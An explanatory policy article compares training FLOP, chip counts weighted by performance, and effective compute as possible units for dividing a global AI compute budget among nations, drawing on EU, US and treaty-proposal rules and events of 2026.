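# FLOP, Chips or Effective Compute: Choosing the Unit of a Global Compute Budget

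## What does a compute budget divide among nations?

A global compute budget would be an international agreement to cap the computing power, or "compute", available for artificial intelligence over some period and divide the cap into national shares. No such treaty exists. The idea belongs to compute governance, a branch of AI policy concerned with steering AI through the hardware it runs on.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the usual case for starting with hardware. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, which makes them hard for a government to ration. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies make the good ones. A supplier can refuse to sell them, an inspector can count them, and a large cluster uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Sastry and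 colleagues list shifting AI development between countries as a possible result of controlling compute, though they disagree among themselves about which measures on their list would be a good idea.

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of text, images or other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers to improve its output. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as to answer a question. Both require an enormous amount of arithmetic. One addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the largest training runs take well over 10^25 of them (a one followed by 25 zeros). FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster, so FLOP and FLOP/s differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. Accelerators, or AI chips, are processors specialised for this arithmetic.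 NVIDIA's H100 is the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own.

A compute budget requires three decisions. The first is the cap, the total amount of AI computing the world may do. The second is the sharing rule, the formula for how many units each nation gets. Equal shares per nation would give Malta as much as India, while shares by population would give India more than two thousand times as much as Malta. Shares in proportion to what nations already have would suit the United States, which hosts almost half of the world's data centres according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026), though a count of buildings is only a rough guide to the chips inside them. The third decision is the allocation unit, the quantity in which the treaty measures both the cap and the shares.

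The choice of unit can affect how much compute each nation gets, even when they have agreed on equal shares. Consider two hypothetical nations, Norland and Sudria, that have made such an agreement. Norland buys the newest chips, each four times as fast as Sudria's. Its researchers also have better algorithms and need half as many operations to train a model of a given quality. Suppose the negotiators set the cap so that the two nations together may run 10^27 operations a year whichever unit they choose, and that both keep their chips equally busy.

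| Unit in which the shares are equal | Operations Norland may run | Operations Sudria may run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Effective compute (FLOP adjusted for better algorithms) | 3.3 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^26 |

Every row uses the same sharing rule and world total. Norland gets four times as many operations as Sudria if the treaty counts chips, and half as many if it counts effective compute. Two delegations could therefore agree on the total and on the principle of equality and still disagree about the unit, which determines how many operations each country gets.

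### Stock and flow

Chips are a stock: a nation has a certain number of them on a given day. Operations are a flow, which accumulates for as long as the chips run. One formula connects the two:

FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their rated speed that the chips reach over the period. It stays well below 100% in practice because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some break.

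A cluster of 10,000 chips, each rated at 990 TFLOP/s, can perform 9.9 × 10^18 operations per second at full speed. That is about NVIDIA's rating for the H100 on 16-bit numbers (one TFLOP/s is 10^12 operations per second). Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the cluster would perform 9.9 × 10^18 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, it would perform about 3.4 × 10^25.

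The 40% is the least certain figure in this calculation. At 30% the same cluster performs 2.6 × 10^25 operations in a hundred days, and at 50% it performs 4.3 × 10^25. An inspector who knows the exact number of chips and the exact dates of the run could therefore still be wrong about the number of operations by a factor of 1.7, unless the operator hands over logs.

A limit on the stock of chips also limits the flow of computation, but the reverse is not true. Those 10,000 chips cannot perform more than about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in a year, even at 100% utilisation, which nobody reaches. A nation with an annual budget of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, however, could own 100,000 of the same chips, run them for ten days, and leave them idle for the rest of the year. It would comply with the budget and still have a cluster ten times as large available if it withdrew from the treaty.

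### The candidate units

**Training FLOP.** A budget in this unit adds up the operations that a nation's developers use for training over, say, a year. Training FLOP is the physical quantity closest to the work that produces a model, and it doesn't depend on which chips did the work. Developers can calculate it from their own records, and lawmakers already use it. Its weak point is that operations leave nothing for an inspector to count afterwards. The budget also leaves out inference, so a nation could run any number of copies of its models without using any of its share.

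**Chips.** A chip budget counts the accelerators installed on a nation's territory, and perhaps those its companies own abroad. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts usually convert the count to a common unit. One is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s with the same total rated speed. Another is total processing performance (TPP), the score used in US export controls, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it multiplies. A chip budget covers both training and inference, since the same chip can do either.

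**Effective compute.** This unit multiplies FLOP by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much model performance a developer gets from a given number of operations, relative to a reference date. If a nation's researchers find a way to reach the same performance with half the operations, each FLOP the nation runs counts double from then on. Researchers disagree about how to measure algorithmic efficiency, and it is unclear whether anyone can measure it well enough for a treaty. Under this unit, unlike the physical ones, a nation could exceed its share by improving its algorithms, without buying a chip or running one for longer.

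Some people count in electricity or money instead. Operators describe data centres in megawatts, and a power meter is easier to read than a training log. But newer chips perform more operations per unit of electricity, so equal megawatts favour whoever has them. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Money is an awkward unit for dividing compute between nations because chip prices differ from country to country, especially where buyers have to get around export controls.

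The GPU-hour, one accelerator running for one hour, falls between a measure of stock and a measure of flow. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of accelerator.) The cluster above would use 24 million GPU-hours in its hundred days. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies log every workload in GPU-hours and publish how they divide their compute between research on stronger models and everything else. In their illustration, the share for this research falls from 66% to 20%. They concede that simple logging would not be reliable if companies had a motive to cheat, and estimate that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6%. That estimate rests on their own reasoning and has not yet been tested. Their scheme covers companies, not nations, but a national budget in FLOP would need much the same records.

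### Training thresholds

Most FLOP figures in AI policy today are training thresholds rather than budgets. A training threshold is the number of FLOP in a single training run above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Neither law prohibits training above its threshold or adds up a country's training runs.

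A draft treaty from 2023 goes much further. Its main provision is a global compute cap, defined as a ban on developing any AI system above an agreed level of computing power. It also provides for emergency response plans, whistleblower protection, and negotiations on an international agency to enforce the ban. A later, more detailed proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China also limits training by FLOP thresholds and relies on tracking chips to verify compliance.

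These caps apply to each run, so every nation faces the same ceiling and none receives a share. Suppose a treaty banned runs above 10^25 FLOP. The 10,000-chip cluster could legally finish three runs just under the ceiling in its hundred days, but the same runs would put the country well over a national budget of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for the year. A per-run cap gives a nation with one such cluster the same rights as a nation with five hundred. That may be sensible if the worry is a single dangerous model, but it doesn't determine how much AI each nation may have in total.

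Most proposals for international institutions don't address that question either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor national AI rules, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement would build on existing export controls and decide who gets access to advanced chips, but it would not give every nation a share of a fixed total. The closest any government has come to setting national shares is a US export rule, issued unilaterally in January 2025 and since rescinded, that set chip quotas for individual countries.

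### Where talks on limits stood in late 2026

The idea of deliberately slowing AI moved into mainstream politics in the second half of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that at the end of July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among democracies, and then attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as verification allowed. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that America must stay ahead of China, and that Xi Jinping was meanwhile offering developing countries a China-led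 network for open-source AI. It also reported that Amodei conceded a verifiable limit between the two powers might be out of reach.

Two weeks later the two governments did agree to talk. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence") that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' wording. The two versions name the dialogue differently but otherwise match closely, and both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Neither mentions a limit on compute. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release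 and for keeping humans in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how that would work or who would monitor it. The next day Trump, who had previously resisted such rules, told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would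 negotiate them, or how they would apply. The two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The more concrete proposals of that month came from people inside the AI companies, and they rely on measures of the model instead of compute. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, called for common limits based partly on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He named no figure. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and outlined a US law to slow development. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, and would block models that pass them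 without matching progress on safety. He also gave no values for the thresholds.

This kind of limit might well be the better safety rule, since it bears directly on what a model can do. But it cannot be divided among nations, because perplexity does not add up across countries. Governments that want national shares will have to use a unit they can sum, which means operations, chips or some adjusted version of them.

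They would also have to reverse their current chip policy. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). NVIDIA's H200, by then a second-tier product, remained the best chip that China could buy under licence. Trump said afterwards that he would be content to sell China none. A budget that guaranteed China a share, in whatever unit, would commit Washington to accepting a level of Chinese computing power that its current policy is meant to prevent.

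## Whom does a budget counted in training FLOP favour?

Whom a FLOP budget favours depends a good deal on the counting rules. Two honest accountants could report different totals for the same training run because they count low-precision operations differently or disagree about where training begins and ends. Each choice gives some nations more operations than others, so delegations would have reason to fight over the rules.

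### From parameters to operations

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model multiplies each of its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, by some input and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic again. The total is about six operations per parameter per token. Developers can use this rule of thumb under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the AI Act:

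C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The formula works for dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many large models now send each token through only some of their parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion per token. With 37 billion parameters and the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With all 671 billion, it gives 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high.

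Developers can also use the chip-and-utilisation formula, as the Commission does for a model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. Assuming 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Long numbers and short numbers

Chips can multiply numbers of different lengths. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits, FP16 in 16 and FP8 in 8. Shorter numbers are less precise, but training tolerates a good deal of rounding, and a chip that supports FP8 typically performs about twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in FP16. A treaty has to specify whether an operation on shorter numbers counts as much as one on longer numbers.

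The Commission counts them all equally. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different rule. This is the draft for a coalition led by the United States and China, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. The draft counts either the equivalent number of FP16 operations or the total operations in the format used, whichever is higher. The table applies each rule to a run of 10^24 operations, converting in proportion to the length of the numbers, as the draft does when rating chips.

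| Format of the run | Every operation counts as one (Commission) | FP16-equivalent only | Whichever is higher (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| FP16 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
| FP8 | 1 × 10^24 | 0.5 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |

If a treaty counted only FP16 equivalents, a nation that moved its training to FP8 could run twice as many operations on the same share, and one that trained in 4-bit numbers could run four times as many. Only nations with recent chips could do this at full speed. The MIRI rule prevents this by counting operations below 16 bits in full. But it still counts each FP32 operation as two, so a nation whose older chips or software work best with 32-bit numbers would get half as many operations. This probably matters little, since most large language models now train mainly in 16 bits or fewer. If negotiators want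 to help the poorer party, though, the Commission's rule would be better, because it counts every operation the same at any precision.

### Which work belongs to training

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, advised regulators to count only pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from a large amount of general data. Post-training comes next and includes fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever produced the good ones. One reason for leaving it out was that fine-tuning at the time usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Another was that many developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep measuring the compute.

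The EU and California both count more than the original training run. The EU's 10^25 threshold applies to the cumulative compute used to develop a model, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples that another model wrote). California's act counts both integer and floating-point operations towards its 10^26 threshold, and it includes the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. President Trump has revoked the 2023 federal executive order, which also used 10^26. Negotiators have no settled practice to follow. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes disagreement over whether to count only pre-training or also post-training and inference.

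The Commission's guidelines are the most detailed public attempt to define which compute counts. Developers generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but for models below the systemic-risk level they include only compute that contributes directly to changing the parameters. The table compares the Commission's list with the MIRI draft, which defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters.

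| Work | Commission, cumulative count | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, with a lower limit for post-training |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts if the data is private, including discarded samples; does not count if the data is public | Unclear |
| Training a large model for a smaller one to imitate (distillation) | Does not count towards the smaller model | Counts as a run of its own |
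| Training a reward model, which scores another model's answers | Does not count | Counts as a run of its own |
| Exploratory experiments | Do not count if they only teach the researchers something | Count if they optimise a model's parameters |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Do not count | Do not count |

The Commission wrote its list to decide whether a single model deserves extra scrutiny. Most of its exclusions are reasonable for that purpose, but they would open gaps in a national budget. A laboratory that generated a huge synthetic dataset could remove the compute from its count by publishing the data, and laboratories in other countries could then train on the data without that compute counting against any of their budgets. Distillation would open a similar gap. If a company in Sudria, the weaker of the two imaginary nations, trains a small model to imitate a large one from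 Norland, only the compute used for the imitation counts against Sudria's budget.

The opposite problem arises when a developer merges existing models or starts from existing weights (a trained model's parameters). The European Commission then wants the operations that trained those weights added to the new model's total. If a treaty summed these totals by country, it would count the same operations against every nation that built on the model. A treaty could instead count each operation once, in the year it happens, against either the country where the chips are located or the home country of the company using them. But other countries could then build on a freely downloadable model without its pre-training counting against their budgets. That would favour nations close behind the leaders and give the leaders a reason to stop publishing their weights.

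### The one-third rule

Under EU law, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company neither knows nor can estimate that figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models, since the Commission generally presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The limit depends on the original model's compute because models with more parameters take more compute to retrain on the same amount of new data. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit for now.

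A threshold of one third of the original model's training compute is far too high for a budget. Ten companies in one country could each take an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and use 9 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it. Together they would use three times as much compute as the original developer, yet each would stay below the threshold. Scher and colleagues would set much lower limits, banning any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP and requiring approval for training runs from 10^22 FLOP upwards.

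The EU had not changed its figures by the summer of 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, still gave 10^23 as the current criterion in July. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The 10^25 threshold looks outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter for the news service MLex, wrote in April that tens of models would pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite pressure from experts and governments.

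### The case for FLOP

Heim and Koessler's main argument for training compute is that developers can calculate it easily and estimate it before training. EU law already depends on such estimates. Developers have to reserve chips months ahead, so the Commission expects an estimate before the large pre-training run begins, and a notification within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under a budget, a government could deduct the estimate from the national share before the run started and correct it afterwards.

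Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit training operations because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Their reason is fair, and it applies even more strongly to a national budget than to their limits on single runs, because a government has to plan a whole year of training in advance.

An inspector can also check operations in two ways, using records of the chips or records of the training run. The cluster of 10,000 H100s performs 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If its operator declares a dense model with 300 billion parameters and 19 trillion training tokens, the six-operations formula gives the same figure. If the operator declares 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives only 1.8 × 10^25. In that case, either the chips stood idle more than the operator admits or they trained something else, and the inspector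 can investigate which. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing the customer's trade secrets.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, US and UK schemes all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. The European Commission also accepts errors of up to 30% either way. If two nations each reported using exactly their full share, one might have used 1.3 times the share and the other 0.7 times, a ratio of almost 1.9. Honest errors would partly cancel out over many runs, but a government that wanted more compute would underreport every time.

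This may be why proposals for FLOP limits tend to add a limit on speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numerical limits. Their caps on a single training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and three also set limits in FLOP/s. Under the MIRI draft, for example, any group of chips faster than 16 H100s must be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a large secret run would take too long to be useful. The FLOP limit therefore depends on an accurate count of chips.

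### Old chips and better algorithms

Compared with a budget in chips, a FLOP budget favours nations with older hardware. NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100, has a rated speed of 312 TFLOP/s, against 990 for the H100. If two nations may each install 10,000 chips, the one with A100s gets less than a third as many operations as the one with H100s. If they may each run 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, both get the same number of operations, but the nation with A100s needs more time and electricity. At 40% utilisation, its 10,000 chips take about 317 days instead of 100. Each A100 draws 400 watts, against 700 for an H100, but over the longer run the A100s use about 30 gigawatt-hours instead of 17, before cooling.

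Only nations with enough chips to use their share have this advantage. A country with 1,000 A100s can perform about 3.9 × 10^24 operations in a year at 40% utilisation. An allowance of 3.4 × 10^25 would be almost nine times what it could use, and the surplus would be worthless unless the treaty let the country sell it or rent chips abroad.

Faster chips still give their owner an advantage that a count of training FLOP leaves out. Suppose that Norland and Sudria own the same number of chips and may each use 5 × 10^26 operations a year for training. Sudria needs the whole year to use its share. Norland's chips are four times as fast, so it finishes at the end of March and can use them for the other nine months to serve customers and run experiments. That gives Norland another 1.5 × 10^27 operations, which don't count towards the budget.

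Norland's better algorithms also let it train two models of a given quality for every one Sudria trains. This gap would exist under any physical unit, but a training budget with the European Commission's exclusions would tend to widen it. The Commission leaves out exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it, such as research that leads to more efficient training techniques. Norland could therefore spend its nine free months looking for ways to get more out of next year's share, which Sudria could not do because its chips were busy all year.

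A stricter definition would help. Under the MIRI draft's wording, an experiment that trains a model is a training run, so if the budget added up all such runs, Norland's research would count against it. Enforcing this would take extensive records. A laboratory may run thousands of small experiments for every model it releases, so inspectors would need something like the log of every workload that Dean and Larsen propose for companies. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that advances frontier AI and allow only approved techniques in runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which demands far more of a signatory than a cap on training.

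### Reinforcement learning and inference since 2024

Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute, partly because the later stages used so little. Since late 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning and on having models reason at length before they answer. The more reinforcement learning a developer does, the more compute a pre-training count misses. A cumulative count like the EU's or California's should include the reinforcement learning, at least in principle.

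Catching reinforcement learning in practice is harder, because much of it looks like ordinary use of a model. The model writes thousands of attempts at a problem, and a program or another model grades them before the parameters change. The chips are doing inference while the model writes the attempts. Inspectors under the MIRI draft would begin by finding out whether chips are training new models or running existing ones, and a laboratory doing reinforcement learning is doing both. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), developers can also spread this kind of training over several sites more easily, since the sites need to exchange parameter updates less often. That makes it harder to match a declared run to one cluster's records.

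Longer reasoning is a bigger problem for the unit. It can raise performance, and the same paper reports that teaching a model to make good use of extra inference can take remarkably little compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. Ansari presents this as a possibility, not a measurement, and a hundredfold saving is probably not typical. Even a twofold or threefold saving would matter in a treaty that gave every party the same number of training operations, because it would favour parties with chips to spare for inference. None of the EU, US and UK schemes that Ansari compares places any obligation on inference.

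Few developers publish how they divide their compute between training and inference, so it is uncertain how much a training budget would leave out. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a ratio of about 1 to 4 between training and inference and predicts that inference's share will grow. The ratio is second-hand, so it is only a rough guide. If it held for a whole nation, a training budget would cover a fifth of its AI compute.

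Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents available at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, these chips would perform roughly 2 × 10^28 operations in a year. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the EU threshold, would use about 5% of that. OpenAI could complete several such runs and still have most of its capacity left for experiments and customers.

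Epoch AI also estimates that the five developers with the most compute, all of them American, used less than half of the world's working AI chips. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers, and recommendation systems such as Instagram's. Epoch AI calls its estimates tentative, and they do not separate training from experiments and inference. But they suggest that a budget limited to large training runs would leave most of the world's AI chips available for other uses, which would favour the countries that own the most chips.

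Negotiators could respond by counting inference too. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting it and found that fifteen already have commercial technology to support them. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater scored seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Ansari rated none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, which is the party that matters most in a treaty between governments. Without logs they could trust, inspectors would have to estimate each nation's operations from its number of chips and an assumed utilisation, so the treaty might as well count chips directly.

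## Whom does a budget counted in chips favour?

Under a budget counted in chips, Norland would lose the nine free months it had under a training budget, because it runs its experiments and its customers' requests on the same chips as its training.

But counting chips also creates problems. The fastest AI chips on sale have more than twenty times the rated speed of some still in use, so a treaty has to specify how much a fast chip counts. A chip can also be located in Malaysia, owned by an American company and used by a Chinese customer, so the treaty has to specify which country's share it counts towards.

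### Counting chips and counting speed

The simplest rule would be a plain count, in which every accelerator uses up one unit of a nation's share. The US government instead weights chips by their total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. The formula doubles it because each step is one multiplication and one addition. The figure must be "non-sparse", so it excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for data full of zeros, which a chip can skip. The bit length is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies.

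An H100 performs 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840. Scher and colleagues use this score in the MIRI draft. The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but those numbers are half as long, so the score stays the same. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the US rules take the highest score.

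| Chip | Approximate TPP | H100s with the same TPP |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 5,000 | 0.3 |
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,840 | 1 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 55,000 | 3.5 |
| NVIDIA VR200 (Vera Rubin) | 140,000 | 8.8 |
| Google TPUv7 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 5,000 | 0.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 0.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 8,000 | 0.5 |

Some of these scores are converted from published ratios. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* equates a TPUv7 with about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn’t About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* gives the 910B a third of the H100's performance and the 910C a third of the B200's. The figures for the Ascend 950 and the B300 are second-hand, from market commentator Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. It cites one think tank for the claim that the 950 is about half as powerful as an H100,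 and Epoch AI for the claim that a B300 is about seven times as powerful as a 950. Huawei's announced speed for the 950 gives about the same score. The VR200's score uses NVIDIA's announced speed for training in 4-bit numbers.

If two nations may each install 100,000 chips, one that buys B300s gets seven times as much rated computing power as one that buys Huawei's Ascend 950s. With VR200s it gets more than seventeen times as much. US export rules probably prevent the nation with Huawei's chips from buying the others. A budget counted in chips would therefore let the United States reduce the value of China's share by tightening those rules, without breaking the treaty.

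Real shipments show a similar gap. Between 2022 and June 2026, China received about 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the computing power, according to Epoch AI data reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *America's Stunning AI Advantage*. The average chip sent to China was thus at most about half as powerful as the average chip sent elsewhere.

A plain chip count also becomes a looser limit every year. A nation at its limit could replace 100,000 A100s with 100,000 B300s and have eleven times the rated computing power without using any more of its share. Computing power per chip can rise quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled.

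The word "chip" is ambiguous. Huawei's 910C is two older processors in one package, which is why it outscores the newer 950. A treaty that counted packages would encourage manufacturers to make them bigger.

A performance-weighted count removes most of these problems, but negotiators would still have to choose the weights. The H100-equivalent, as Epoch AI calculates it, compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, or on 16-bit numbers for chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic. TPP and the H100-equivalent agree for most chips. They differ for the B300, because NVIDIA made it especially fast on 4-bit numbers. A B300 counts as about 3.5 H100s by TPP but only about 2.5 by 8-bit speed. A country whose chips were all B300s would therefore use up its share about 40% faster under a treaty in TPP than under one in H100-equivalents.

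### What rated speed leaves out

Because chips spend so much time waiting for data, a chip with a low rated speed can still be very useful. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US limits on speed. It has about 15% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), but it has more memory and can read from it faster, so it is much better for inference than its TPP suggests. If a treaty counted only speed, manufacturers would have a strong incentive to design more chips like it.

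In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index meant to capture what rated speed omits. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. Each request is assumed to have 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result depends on the size and speed of the memory, the links between chips, and how well the chip handles short numbers, as well as on arithmetic speed.

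The newest chips score much higher on the index than on rated speed. A Russian trade-press summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that one GB300 (the B300 paired with NVIDIA's own processor) can do the inference work of eight H200s, and one VR200 can do the work of about 2.2 GB300s. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, the world's inference capacity by this measure grew 4.6-fold, while its peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, accounted for about 73% of the inference capacity and 50% of the peak speed.

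Suppose Norland and Sudria have equal shares measured in TPP, and Norland fills its share with GB300s and Sudria with H200s. Each GB300 uses as much of Norland's share as about three and a half H200s would but does the work of eight, so Norland could serve more than twice as many requests as Sudria.

That advantage might be mostly theoretical, however. The index leaves out software, and when Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. If H200s come closer to theirs, the two nations would be almost equal. The index also describes one kind of work, and its ratios would differ for training.

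For Huawei's chips, the error probably runs the other way. Huawei has overtaken NVIDIA as the largest source of AI computing power in China by rated speed, but Epoch AI warns that this may not hold for real performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says that memory and software strongly affect what a chip can do, but uses rated speed anyway because nobody has a better common measure. Heffernan adds that Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them into each system and using far more electricity. Matching 72 B300s on TPP would take about 500 Ascend 950s, and the links between them would have to carry much more traffic. China's engineers might struggle to use all of that rated speed, but it would still count against China's share.

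TPP adds chips up, so ten thousand chips in one building count the same as ten thousand spread across a hundred towns, although only the first group can easily train a single large model. It also ignores how busy the chips are. A treaty could publish a table of agreed weights and revise it as chips and software change, but every revision would alter national shares, and delegations would know in advance which chips they wanted given less weight.

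### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the United States wrote national quotas of AI chips into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued them in an interim final rule that became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), argued that advanced models could help amateurs develop weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks, but would also bring large benefits to users who kept the technology secure. BIS therefore wanted to decide who could have the chips and on what terms.

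The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, faced no quota. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could get almost nothing. Nearly everyone else, including India, Brazil, Poland and Saudi Arabia, was in a middle group where each country had a quota.

Most countries in the middle group had the same quota for 2025 to 2027, 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,840 TPP each. The quota did not depend on population, so Malta's came to about one H100 for every 11 people and India's to about one for every 29,000. A government could double its quota by signing a security agreement with Washington, and orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count towards the quota.

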